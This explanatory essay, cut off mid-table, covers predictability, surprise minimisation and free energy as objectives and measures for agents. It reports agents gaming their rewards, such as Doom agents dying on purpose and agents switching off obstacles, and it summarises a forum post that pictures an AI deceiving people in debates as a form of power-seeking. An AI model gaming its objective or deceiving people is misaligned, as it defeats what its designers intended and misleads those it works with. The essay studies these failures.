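# Predictability of future states as an objective for agents and as a measure of capability

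## What predictability can mean, and the information theory behind it

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a robot or a chess program. People who study agents would like a general measure of capability, meaning the ability to bring about or handle a wide range of outcomes. Tests of single skills don't provide one, because results such as a chess rating and a time through a maze share no scale. Several proposals from neuroscience, robotics and artificial intelligence turn to predictability instead, which raises the question of whether a single number for how predictable the future is to an agent could measure how capable it is.

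*power seeking minimising free energy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of a chess game between Alice and Bob, and treats Alice's power as "her ability to predict future states". If Alice could read Bob's mind, she would know every reply he was going to make. Each yes-or-no fact about Bob that she doesn't know doubles the number of ways the game might go, so n such facts leave 2ⁿ branches. The post equates gaining power with reducing the number of branches.

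*Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (Chen and Prokopenko, 2024) compares three quantities used in other versions of the idea. Free energy is a computable upper bound on how surprising an agent's observations are under its model of the world. Predictive information is the information the past provides about the future. Empowerment is the most that an agent's actions could affect what it later senses. All three are built from the same few definitions. They differ because "predictable" has several meanings, and an agent can do well on one while doing badly on another.

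### The loop of state, action and next state

The usual model comes from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject, divides time into steps. At each step, the agent receives a description of the environment's state, $s$, and picks an action, $a$. The environment then moves to a next state, $s'$, with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. For each state and action, the probabilities of the next states add up to 1. Capital letters $S$, $A$ and $S'$ denote the corresponding random variables.

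One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans and has a battery that is either high or low. When the battery is high, the robot can wait, which leaves it high, or search for cans, which leaves it high with some probability and otherwise drains it to low. The probability is a symbol in the chapter, and the calculations below use 3/4.

Someone has to decide what counts as a state, which could be a list of raw sensor readings or something as coarse as "high" and "low". The model requires the state to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future (the Markov property). The chapter treats this as a restriction on the description, not on the world. If an old battery drained faster than a new one, for example, the state would have to include the battery's age as well as whether its charge was "high" or "low". The level of detail also affects how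 predictable things look. A thermometer that reads in hundredths of a degree is much harder to forecast than one in the same room at the same time that shows only "warm" or "cold".

The line between agent and environment is also a matter of choice. The textbook's rule is that whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, so a robot's own motors and sensors usually fall outside the agent. The line marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. A person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works, and can then predict the result of any single twist with certainty, but still fail to solve it because they don't know which sequence of twists leads to the state they want.

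Chen and Prokopenko use a fuller loop with four parts. The state of the world affects the sensor, the sensor and earlier memories affect the memory, the memory guides the action, and the action and the old state of the world produce the new state. The extra parts matter when sensors are poor. An agent may move something without detecting that it moved, or observe something it cannot move.

The horizon is the number of steps over which prediction or control is judged. A state is reachable if some sequence of the agent's actions can bring it about within the horizon. For example, suppose an agent on a square grid can step north, south, east or west, or stay put. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) use these moves in the maze examples in *Empowerment*. Without walls, a horizon of one step gives 5 action sequences and 5 reachable squares. Two steps give 25 sequences but only 13 squares, because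 many sequences end on the same square. Five steps give 3,125 sequences and 61 squares. The number of action sequences therefore grows much faster with the horizon than the number of reachable squares.

### Entropy, surprise and shared information

Claude Shannon introduced the quantities in this part in 1948, for the study of communication. The basic one is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable:

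$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. Four equally likely states have an entropy of 2 bits, and two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the state. If the four probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits. It is lower because asking about the most likely state first now reduces the average number of questions. A variable with only one possible value has an entropy of 0.

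If a model gives an event probability $q$, the surprise when that event occurs is $-\log_2 q$. This is 1 bit for an event with probability 1/2 and 3 bits for one with probability 1/8. Entropy is the average surprise of an observer whose probabilities are correct. An observer with the wrong probabilities has a higher average. Suppose four possible events have true probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, but the observer assigns them 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Their surprises are 3, 3, 2 and 1 bits, which average 2.625 bits when weighted by the true probabilities. The entropy accounts for 1.75 bits, which no model can remove without further information. The remaining 0.875 bits come from the observer's mistaken probabilities. The total alone doesn't show how much of the surprise comes from the observer's errors and how much from the unpredictability of the events.

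Further information, when there is some, lowers uncertainty. Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains about one variable once another is known:

$$H(Y \mid X) = \sum_x p(x)\,H(Y \mid X = x)$$

The can-collecting robot, starting with a high battery, might search half the time and wait half the time. After waiting, its next battery level is certain, so the entropy is 0. After searching, the level is high with probability 3/4 and low with probability 1/4, so the entropy is 0.811 bits. The average, $H(S' \mid A)$, is 0.406 bits. For an observer who didn't know the action, the probability of a low battery would be 1/8 and the entropy would be 0.544 bits.

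The difference between those two numbers, 0.138 bits, is the mutual information between the action and the next state:

$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A)$$

The mutual information between the action and the battery level is small because searching usually ends the same way as waiting. Mutual information is symmetric, so one can learn as much about the action from the battery level as about the battery level from the action. Chance agreement does not increase it. A broken lamp that flickers on and off at random will match its switch half the time, but the mutual information between the two is 0.

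Mutual information does not show what causes what. If it rains on half of all days and a woman with a perfect forecast takes her umbrella on exactly those days, the umbrella and the rain share 1 bit of information, but she has no influence on the weather. Salge and colleagues therefore insist that a measure of influence needs interventions, in which someone sets the action independently of everything else and sees what follows, instead of relying on patterns in past behaviour. If the woman tossed a coin to decide whether to take her umbrella, her choice and the rain would share no information.

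Channel capacity goes one step further and asks for the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs could achieve:

$$C = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$$

For the robot with a high battery, an even split between searching and waiting gives 0.138 bits of mutual information. The best split, searching about 38% of the time, gives only slightly more, 0.145 bits. The difference between mutual information and capacity matters more for a robot that always waits. Its mutual information is 0 because its actions never vary, but its capacity is still 0.145 bits because capacity depends on what the robot could do, regardless of what it usually does.

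### Four senses of "predictable"

A lamp on a wall, seen once a second, is enough to separate the meanings.

People often use "predictability" to mean that the agent forecasts accurately. The measure is then the average surprise of the agent's own model, and lower is better. This score depends on both the agent and what it is predicting. An agent that gives even odds to each flash of a randomly flickering lamp has learned everything there is to learn, while one that gives even odds to a lamp that alternates between on and off has learned nothing, yet both score 1 bit per flash.

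They may instead mean that outcomes vary little, so that $H(S')$ is low. A lamp that is always on is predictable in this sense, whether or not any agent is watching. The alternating lamp is not, because half its states are on and half are off, so $H(S')$ is 1 bit.

Predictability can also mean that the past carries much information about the future. Chen and Prokopenko write this as the entropy of the future minus the entropy that remains once the past is known. The alternating lamp scores 1 bit, because its next state has 1 bit of entropy and none remains once the last flash is known. The lamp that is always on scores 0 because its future has no entropy to begin with, and the random lamp scores 0 because knowing its past doesn't reduce the entropy of its future. It is odd for a measure of predictability to give complete order and complete randomness the same score, and this distinguishes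 it from low variety.

Finally, predictability can mean that the outcome is fixed once the action is chosen. In *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) write the loop as $(S,A) \rightarrow S'$ and call $H(S' \mid S,A)$ the forward predictive uncertainty, meaning how uncertain the result remains given what the agent knew and did. It is 0 for a lamp with a working switch. It is also 0 for the alternating lamp with a switch that isn't wired to anything, because the current state alone determines the next one. Control therefore also requires what Hafez and colleagues list separately as "effect", which means that the action must change what happens next beyond what the state already predicts, or $I(A;S' \mid S) > 0$.

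Accurate forecasting and control can produce the same perfect record. Csaky (2026) proves in *Prediction and Empowerment* that an agent can reach perfect prediction either by identifying the hidden facts that determine the outcome or by overwriting the outcome, which means setting it without learning what it would have been. For example, someone could predict whether a lamp will be on in a minute by studying its wiring or by controlling the switch.

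The post defines the variables that an agent controls as those over which it has full predictive power. Under that definition, Alice controls tomorrow's sunrise. Reading Bob's mind would help her choose her moves and make a winning line easier to find, if one exists. In a lost position, it would only show her all the ways she is going to lose. Her forecasts would be perfect and her moves would still change the board, but none of those changes would help her. Whether prediction amounts to capability depends on what an agent can do with the forecast, but the post's definition counts full predictive power as control regardless.

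### Measures and objectives

Any of these quantities can be a measure that a researcher computes for an agent from outside, or an objective that a designer tells the agent to maximise. The arithmetic may be identical, but an agent with an objective looks for ways to raise the number, including ways that the researcher who proposed it never considered.

The reinforcement-learning textbook has a chess example. Strong players tend to take more of their opponents' pieces, so the number of captures is some indication of skill. But a program rewarded for captures might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game, so the textbook recommends rewarding only winning.

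This general pattern is called Goodhart's law. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control, and Strathern later gave the familiar version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Taken literally, that version is too strong, because some proxies still track their targets when they are optimised. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the narrower point that a correlation between a proxy and a target, found under one set of conditions, does not establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the target. A proxy therefore has to be tested while it is being optimised.

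Csaky gives a condition under which a substitute is safe. Let $J(u)$ be the score of an option $u$ and $K(u)$ the value of what one actually wants, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Work out the gap $J - K$ for every option open to the agent, and let $\Omega$ be the difference between the largest gap and the smallest. An agent that picks the option with the highest score then loses at most $\Omega$ of what one wanted. The proof takes one line. Write $\hat{u}$ for the option with the highest score and $u^*$ for the option that is really best:

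$$K(u^*) - K(\hat{u}) = [J(u^*) - J(\hat{u})] + [(J(\hat{u}) - K(\hat{u})) - (J(u^*) - K(u^*))]$$

The first bracket cannot be positive, because $\hat{u}$ has the highest score, and the second is at most $\Omega$.

Suppose an employer pays a weather forecaster for accurate forecasts but wants skill. Carrying on as before yields 0.5 for both accuracy and skill, and studying pressure charts yields 0.7 for both. With only these two options, the gap between accuracy and skill is always 0, so accuracy is a perfect guide. Now suppose the forecaster can also transfer to a desert where it never rains, which yields accuracy 1.0 but leaves skill at 0.5. $\Omega$ rises to 0.5, the forecaster chooses the desert, and the employer gets 0.2 less skill than if the forecaster had studied the charts. Only the list of options has changed, not the score. Since adding options can raise $\Omega$ but never lower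 it, a score that guides a weak agent well may misguide a stronger one that has more ways to act.

Work on Goodhart's law also examines how optimizing a proxy harder affects the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the goal as the proxy plus a discrepancy, $G = M + \xi$, then considers only cases where the proxy exceeds a cutoff and raises that cutoff. In the benign case, the proxy stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum. In the weak case, the two stop being correlated, and in the strong case, the goal falls to its minimum. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy, which is roughly how common very large discrepancies are compared with very large values of the goal. If they are common enough, the highest proxy values come mostly from large discrepancies, and raising the proxy harms the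 goal.

Homeokinesis, a principle already tried in robots, has the robot act so that an adaptive model of the world can predict the results well. Salge and colleagues note that mechanisms of this kind tend to settle the agent in stable, easily predictable surroundings, so designers must add something to keep its behaviour rich. This counts against prediction as an objective but much less against prediction as a measure, because a researcher can compare robots' forecasts of the same film, which gives them no chance to choose one that is easier to predict.

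### Four rooms

The differences are easier to calculate in four small worlds. In each, the agent has four actions, sees the current state exactly, and looks one step ahead.

The dark room has a single state, and no action changes it. The noise room has four states and moves to one of them at random at each step, with probability 1/4 each, whatever the agent does. The clock room also has four states and runs through them in a fixed order, whatever the agent does. The lever room has four states too, but the agent's action alone determines the next state, and each action leads to a different one.

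The numbers below are for an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random, with each state of the clock equally likely when the agent enters. $H(S')$ is the uncertainty about the next state for someone who knows neither the current state nor the action, and $H(S' \mid S,A)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows both.

| Room | What sets the next state | $H(S')$ | $H(S' \mid S,A)$ |
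|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | There is only one state | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Noise | Chance | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Clock | The current state | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Lever | The action | 2 bits | 0 bits |

These entries could change under different descriptions. A camera good enough to follow the dust in the dark room would distinguish a great many states there. Csaky models apparent randomness as ignorance of starting conditions and hidden noise, and the noise room could be driven from a long printed list of random digits. An agent that had read the list would face no uncertainty. The agent in the noise room has no such list, so the figure of 2 bits still applies.

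The random choice of actions affects $H(S')$ only in the lever room. If the agent always pulled the same lever, $H(S')$ would fall to 0 there, and an observer who knew only that number could mistake the lever room for the dark room. In the clock room, $H(S')$ is the same however the agent acts.

The clock and lever rooms have the same entries in both columns. $H(S' \mid S,A)$ conditions on the current state and the action together, so it does not show which of them makes the next state predictable. In the clock room, an agent that ignored its own actions would predict the next state just as well. In the lever room, it could only guess among four states, even though its own actions select which one occurs.

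## The view that capable agents reduce surprise

A human body stays at about 37 °C in a snowstorm and in a sauna, and it keeps its blood pressure and water content within narrow limits. Very few of the possible arrangements of a body's matter are alive, yet a living body keeps returning to those few for decades.

The view that capable agents reduce surprise starts from the fact that an animal's usual states are ones it can survive in, so an unusual state is often dangerous. *The Computational Anatomy of Visual Neglect* uses blood pressure as its example. The sensors and reflexes that regulate blood pressure implicitly "expect" a reading within the safe range. This means only that they behave, without any thought, as though safe readings were very probable, so a reading outside the range has a high surprise.

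*Answering Schrödinger's question* applies this to organisms in general. An organism will probably revisit a small number of characteristic states, so the distribution over its states has low entropy, and natural selection has favoured systems that could keep that entropy low. Much of human skill seems to serve the same end. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) point out in *SMiRL* that people build cities that supply water, food and electricity and protect them from heat, cold and storms. Keeping conditions steady despite constant disturbance takes a lot of ability, which is the best reason to expect surprise and capability to be connected.

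### The free-energy principle

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, expressed the idea mathematically. His free-energy principle holds that living systems keep their free energy low. He and others built active inference, a theory of perception and action, on this principle.

Free energy is used because surprise is hard to calculate. Suppose an agent receives an observation $o$, and its model contains hidden states of the world, $s$, that could have caused it. To find the probability of $o$, the agent has to add up $p(o \mid s)\,p(s)$ over every hidden state. If the hidden state consists of thirty yes-or-no facts, the sum has more than a billion terms. When a critic asked what free energy added to the idea of minimising surprise, Friston answered in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved* (2010) that an agent can quantify free energy but not surprise.

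Let $q(s)$ be the agent's current belief about the hidden state. Its free energy is

$$F = \sum_s q(s)\log_2\frac{q(s)}{p(o,s)}$$

Since $p(o,s) = p(s \mid o)\,p(o)$, this is the same as

$$F = -\log_2 p(o) + \sum_s q(s)\log_2\frac{q(s)}{p(s \mid o)}$$

The first term is the surprise. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's belief is from the one it should hold after seeing $o$. The divergence is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. Free energy equals surprise when the two beliefs are the same.

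To see why an agent can compute $F$, split the joint probability the other way, as $p(o \mid s)\,p(s)$:

$$F = \sum_s q(s)\log_2\frac{q(s)}{p(s)} - \sum_s q(s)\log_2 p(o \mid s)$$

*The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* calls these two parts complexity and accuracy. Complexity is how far the agent's new belief is from its previous one, and accuracy is how well the new belief accounts for the observation. Both depend only on things the agent already has, and the agent can estimate them without the billion-term sum if $q$ has a simple enough form.

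Suppose a lizard on a rock has a model that gives a clear sky a probability of 3/4 and a cloudy one 1/4. Its skin feels cool with probability 1/6 under a clear sky and 1/2 under cloud, so cool skin has an overall probability of 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4 and a surprise of 2 bits. If the lizard's skin feels cool and it hasn't yet revised its belief about the sky, its free energy is 2.19 bits. Given cool skin, clear and cloudy skies are equally likely. Adopting that belief lowers the lizard's free energy to 2 bits, the lowest it can reach by revising its belief about the sky.

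The lizard can also move to a warmer rock. Warm skin has a probability of 3/4 under the same model, which is a surprise of only 0.42 bits. *Embodied inference and spatial cognition* makes the same division between perception, which closes the gap between free energy and surprise, and action, which reduces the surprise. Friston also applies the principle to the slower processes of learning, which changes the connections in a brain, and evolution, which changes the kind of body and model an animal starts with.

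The lizard's probabilities serve as both forecasts and requirements. In a cold week its skin would be cool most of the time, and a good forecaster would start to expect that. But a lizard that expected cool skin would not be surprised by it and would stop looking for warm rocks. The model therefore has to treat warm skin as a requirement and keep its probability high even when the evidence is against it.

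The principle's empirical content is also open to question. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) calls the principle "(almost) tautological" and compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which describes motion in general but doesn't explain how to throw a ball. On that account, evidence could not falsify the mathematics but might falsify its application to a particular class of things. Seth (2020) defends the principle and sees its lasting value in the testable hypotheses it generates. Either way, the principle cannot rank agents by itself, because the lizard and the rock both persist. A measure of capability must also specify which states count, whose model supplies the probabilities, and what is disturbing the agent.

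### Power as prediction

The LessWrong post about Alice and Bob's chess game defines power using free energy, a concept from active inference. It divides the variables that determine the board into those Alice controls and those Bob controls. Spectators who might affect the game go on Bob's side, since everything Alice doesn't control is environment to her. Her power increases as the uncertainty from that side decreases, and is greatest when none remains.

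In terms of the formulas above, if Alice doesn't know the answers to n yes-or-no questions about Bob, with both answers to each equally likely, then the entropy of his play is n bits, and her average free energy can't be lower than that. Learning one of the answers lowers that minimum by one bit.

The post suggests using this as a score for power-seeking in AI systems. For example, an AI that got better at deceiving people in a debate could better predict how the debate would end, which the post counts as a fall in free energy. The post proposes experiments along these lines but reports none, and its author expects there are better ways to describe the idea.

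One weakness is the assumption that Alice's share and the environment's share add up to 1, so that whatever one loses the other gains. In chess, an exchange of queens usually leaves both players with fewer options. Counting branches has a similar problem. Suppose Alice has eight sensible moves and Bob has four replies to each, for 32 continuations. If she could read his mind, eight would remain, and she could choose among them. If she instead entered a line where each player had only one legal move, one would remain. By the count of branches, the forced line is better, even if it ends with Alice in checkmate.

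Elsewhere the post treats branches as valuable. It discusses chess programs that score positions at random yet play better when they search further ahead. Its explanation is that deeper search leads them to positions with many continuations, at least one of which is likely to score well. So Alice should want few branches that depend on Bob and many that depend on her, and these two preferences can't be combined into a single number for how predictable the game is.

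### Training agents to avoid surprise

Berseth and colleagues built agents that learn from surprise alone, without a score or goal. Their method, SMiRL (surprise minimising reinforcement learning), rewards an agent for reaching states that resemble those it has already visited in the same episode (one run of a game or simulation).

1. The agent receives the current state $s_t$, the number of steps so far, and $\theta_t$, the parameters of a probability distribution that summarises the states visited up to now.
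2. The agent acts, and the environment moves to a new state, $s_{t+1}$.
3. The agent receives the reward $r_t = \log p_{\theta_t}(s_{t+1})$, which is the surprise of the new state with its sign reversed.
4. The program adds the new state to the record and refits the distribution, which gives $\theta_{t+1}$.
5. After collecting enough experience, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, towards a higher total reward.

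In the Tetris version, the board is 4 squares wide and 10 high, and the distribution records how often each square has been full. If a square was empty on nine of the last ten boards, it contributes $\log_2 0.9 = -0.15$ to the reward if it is empty on the next board and $\log_2 0.1 = -3.32$ if it is full. New pieces keep falling and completed rows disappear, so an agent has to keep completing rows to keep the board looking the same.

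The agent needs to see $\theta_t$ because the reward depends on the past. The same board can earn a high reward in one episode and a low one in another, so the board alone wouldn't satisfy the Markov property. Including the parameters also lets the agent plan for how they will change. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot in bad weather. Building a shelter takes the robot through unfamiliar states, but once inside, it sees the same calm surroundings for a long time.

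The average surprise under the fitted distribution is an upper bound on the entropy of the states the agent visits, much as free energy is an upper bound on surprise. SMiRL therefore trains agents to make their states predictable in the sense of having low variety, and it does not reward them for accurately forecasting states that keep changing.

After 3,000 rounds of training, the Tetris agent played almost perfectly and stopped losing games, matching an agent trained on the game's real reward. In two levels of the shooting game Doom, agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid braced itself at the edge of a cliff, and another stayed on a pedestal while the simulation threw boxes at it. Novelty-seeking agents did badly at the same tasks, piling up Tetris blocks in ever newer patterns and jumping off the cliff.

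Berseth and colleagues chose these environments because they are unstable, meaning they produce surprises even if the agent does nothing in particular. They checked this by comparing each agent's estimated state entropy with that of an agent acting at random. In Tetris, SMiRL lowered the entropy by 11.9, while a novelty seeker raised it by only 1.5. In one Doom level, SMiRL lowered it by 43.1 and the novelty seeker barely changed it. The pattern reversed in the Atari game Berzerk, where SMiRL lowered entropy by only 2.9 and the novelty seeker raised it by 17.2. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games for this reason. The results support a connection between low surprise and skill in environments where keeping the state stable takes skill, of which Tetris is an unusually good example.

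Even there, the reward was a good guide to skilful play only after the designers had removed easier ways to earn it. The Doom agents learned to die as soon as possible, because the next episode would begin in a familiar state, so Berseth and colleagues made them invulnerable during training. In Tetris, an agent could keep entropy low by quickly stacking pieces in one tower and losing, so the designers let the episode continue on a fresh board after each loss. The same problem arises with the weather forecaster who could move to the desert.

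The agents also had trouble reaching predictable places when they had to pass through surprising ones first. In a haunted-house maze, enemies chased the agent, and a safe room lay behind doors that moved between episodes. With SMiRL alone, the agent didn't explore enough to reach the room. When Berseth and colleagues added a curiosity bonus for visiting new places, the agent found it. It met more surprise early on but much less later.

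Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get the benefits of both motives by letting the agent switch between them. Before each episode, a selection algorithm decides whether to reward low surprise or high surprise. It then gets feedback on how far the agent's state entropy, $H$, ended up from that of a random agent:

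$$f = \left|\frac{H - H_{\text{random}}}{H_{\text{random}}}\right|$$

If the random agent's entropy is 10, a surprise minimiser that reaches 4 scores 0.6 and a surprise maximiser that reaches 12 scores 0.2, so the algorithm will come to favour minimising. The reasoning is that a random agent doesn't respond to anything that happens, so an agent with very different entropy must be exerting some control.

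In a maze where nothing else moved, a pure surprise minimiser stood still, while the switching agent learned to seek surprise and reached the goal. In a large field of randomly moving butterflies, catching them made the scene less changeable. The switching agent chose to minimise surprise there, and it caught more than half of them without being rewarded for it. It also learned to play Tetris. In the Atari game Freeway, the pure minimiser scored zero. The switching agent did slightly better than a pure surprise maximiser, but an agent trained on the game's score beat both.

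The switching agent did worse when Hugessen and colleagues packed the butterflies more densely. A random agent then catches many of them by accident, so an agent differs most from a random one by avoiding butterflies, and the switching agent learned to do this. Results on five simplified Atari games were also mixed. In Space Invaders and Seaquest, an agent playing for the real score had about the same entropy as one acting at random, so entropy was hardly any help in telling which agent was playing well.

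### Adding predictability to a task

A less ambitious approach gives the agent a task and makes predictability a secondary objective. Berseth and colleagues added the SMiRL reward to the task reward of a humanoid learning to walk, which sped up learning and reduced falls. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) did the same for a program that sets energy prices. A weight of about 0.12 on the surprise term worked best, and energy use became steadier.

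Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, charge the agent for information. The agent turns each state into a short internal summary, $z$, and also predicts the next summary from the current one and its action. Its reward becomes

$$\tilde r = r + \lambda\left[\log m(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t) - \log \phi(z_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $m$ is the agent's prediction, $\phi$ is the encoder that produces the summary, and $\lambda$ is the price per bit. If the encoder settles on one summary with certainty and the agent had given that summary a probability of 1/8, the agent pays for 3 bits. If it had given it a probability of 1/2, it pays for only 1. The agent can save money by improving its predictions, and it can also save by staying in situations where prediction is easy.

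In a driving simulation, agents that used fewer bits of information passed fewer cars. When they could not overtake, they left a larger gap to the car in front, because driving within 15 metres of it required more information. Slower driving is easier to predict and, for many purposes, better, but it earns less reward on this task.

Eysenbach and colleagues compared their method with other ways of limiting information. On a simulated walking robot with a limit of 0.3 bits per observation, it scored 3,562 points, against 1,978 for a method with a recurrent network and about 530 for two simpler ones. Their agents also handled missing observations, heavier bodies and slippery ground better than less compressed agents did. However, agents with a tight information limit often score lower on the task they trained for, which Eysenbach and colleagues think is probably unavoidable.

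They also prove that if an agent uses $C$ bits per episode, acting on its predictions instead of its observations reduces its return by at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible return. This bound is a tenth of $R_{\max}$ when $C = 0.02$, but it equals $R_{\max}$ when $C = 2$, and an agent using 0.3 bits per observation reaches 2 bits in seven observations. The guarantee is therefore too weak to explain how well the agents did in practice.

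Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, want robots whose movements other people and machines can anticipate. Their agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\right] - k\,\bar h$$

The first part is the ordinary reward, with later rewards counting for less. The second is a weight $k$ times the entropy rate $\bar h$, which is the average uncertainty about the next state given the states so far.

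The entropy rate differs from the quantity that SMiRL reduces. Like the alternating lamp, an agent that alternates between two places has an entropy rate of 0, but SMiRL penalises it because its states have an entropy of 1 bit.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues replace the entropy rate with a quantity that is easier to calculate, the forward predictive uncertainty of Hafez and colleagues. This is the uncertainty about the next state given the current state and the action. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that if a fixed rule for choosing actions minimises this uncertainty, it also minimises the entropy rate. The agent learns a model of its environment during training and estimates the uncertainty from the model's errors.

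On a simulated highway, a small weight ($k = 0.1$) raised the average reward per episode from the ordinary agent's 18.88 points to 21.05. The predictable agent drove more slowly, at 5.11 instead of 5.62, and stopped overtaking, so its episodes lasted longer. The gain came from these longer episodes, since the agent earned slightly less per step. Dividing the average reward by the average episode length gives about 0.77 points per step for the ordinary agent, 0.74 with $k = 0.1$ and 0.71 with $k = 1$.

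The tests on simulated walking robots show what happens as predictability gets more weight. These are average rewards when each agent always takes its preferred action:

| Weight on predictability, $k$ | Walker | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,145 | 3,014 | 5,192 |
| 0.05 | 3,414 | 3,185 | 5,116 |
| 0.1 | 2,279 | 2,634 | 5,342 |
| 0.25 | 1,794 | 1,612 | 5,687 |
| 0.5 | 1,212 | 1,218 | 4,463 |

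The standard deviations range from about 960 to 1,740, so the small gains could easily be chance. The losses at the bottom of the table are much larger, about 60% for Walker and Ant. The Ant agents at $k = 0.5$ became very predictable and much worse at the task. They survived longer than the ordinary agents (986 steps out of 1,000, compared with 808) and moved within a tiny part of the available range.

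Two smaller tasks show how an agent can find predictability in its surroundings. In one, an agent had to cross a room with moving obstacles, which it could stop with a switch if it accepted a reward of 0.95 instead of 1. Ordinary agents dodged the obstacles, while the predictable agents consistently switched them off, a simple case of overwriting. In the other, part of the floor was slippery and sometimes spun the robot round, and the predictable agents took the dry route. Both choices are sensible when the loss is so small, but the agents made them for the sake of predictability and would also have switched off something useful if the weight on predictability had been high enough.

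### The dark room

An agent that aims to avoid surprise should, it seems, find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this as a recurrent puzzle for such theories. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith revived it more recently. According to the review *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, he grants that staying in the dark would reduce surprise, and takes the fact that this choice is a dead end as evidence that perception and action have other purposes.

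Defenders reply that surprise depends on the model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes the entropy of an agent's states, $H[S]$, from their surprise under a particular model, $H[S \mid m]$. Animals come with prior beliefs that they will not be dehydrated or short of sugar, so for most of them a long stay in a dark room would be very surprising. Suppose a mouse's model assigns probability 1/64 to being hungry and 1/4 to each of three sights it might meet while foraging. Being hungry in the dark then gives 6 bits of surprise per step and foraging gives 2, so the mouse reduces its surprise by going out to forage.

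The reply succeeds against the claim that the free-energy principle predicts that animals will generally stay in dark rooms. But the mouse leaves the room because of the 1/64. An animal whose model expected darkness would stay, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a bat might. The same paper finds that the location of the free-energy minimum depends on whether the model includes preferences. Minimising free energy amounts to getting an accurate picture of the world when the model has no preferences, and also means obtaining preferred observations when it does.

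It is possible to put any goal into the model this way. Let $r(o)$ be the reward for an observation, and give each observation a probability $p(o) = 2^{r(o)}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then

$$-\log_2 p(o) = \log_2 Z - r(o)$$

Since $Z$ is constant, the action with the lowest expected surprise is the one with the highest expected reward. An agent that wants money and an agent that wants solitude both minimise surprise, under different models. Berseth and colleagues note that many active-inference methods encode the task's reward as a prior of this kind. In their own Tetris experiments, when they started the record of visited states with pictures of a checkerboard, the same algorithm that had learned to clear rows arranged its blocks into a checkerboard.

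More recent debate has focused on this point. Sun and Firestone (2020) object that people dance, read poetry and ride rollercoasters, sometimes for the sake of the surprise, and that it's hard to explain all of this as exploration that will be useful later. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that goals are predictions with high precision, meaning they carry a lot of weight against contrary evidence. Some of these predictions are innate, such as those about basic bodily needs, while others come from habit or from parents and peers. Their order of importance isn't fixed, as a hunger strike shows. High precision would explain how the lizard can keep expecting warm skin through a cold week. It doesn't explain why a given prediction should have high precision, and in that account this is the same as asking why the agent has that goal.

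*Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) relies on expected free energy, which scores actions by their expected results. In its usual form, an action scores well if it should lead to preferred observations or to information about hidden states. An agent that doesn't know what is outside the dark room therefore has a reason to look. This improves on avoiding surprise from one moment to the next, and the haunted-house experiment shows why an agent might need it. Still, an agent that had finished exploring would have nothing more to learn outside, and without preferences it would have no reason to stay there.

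Klein objects instead that predictive processing, the family of theories in which the brain works by predicting its inputs, arguably has no satisfying account of how a real brain handles motivation within its limits of space, speed and energy. A theory can predict the right behaviour and still be wrong about what produces it. According to *The Problems with Prediction*, the difficulty depends on how much the theory covers. With the broadest versions, one can say a great deal about which surroundings suit an organism, but it becomes increasingly puzzling how things without brains minimise surprise.

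Low surprise is an unreliable measure of capability because an agent that expects little can achieve it easily. A limpet that expects only wet rock may be surprised less often than a person who expects good health, interesting work and a happy family. If surprise is relative to each agent's own model, the difference between their scores mostly reflects what each requires.

Learning the model from experience, as SMiRL does, removes this freedom, but then the original objection applies again. Suppose the agent in the lever room begins by counting one imaginary visit to each of the four states and then pulls the same lever every time. After four pulls, it gives the next state a probability of 5/8, which is a surprise of 0.68 bits. After 96 pulls, the probability is 97/100 and the surprise is 0.04 bits. The surprise keeps falling towards 0, which is its constant value for the agent in the dark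 room.

In the long run, the scores for different rooms and behaviours are as follows.

| Room and behaviour | Average surprise under the fitted distribution | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Lever room, same lever every time | 0 bits | 0 bits |
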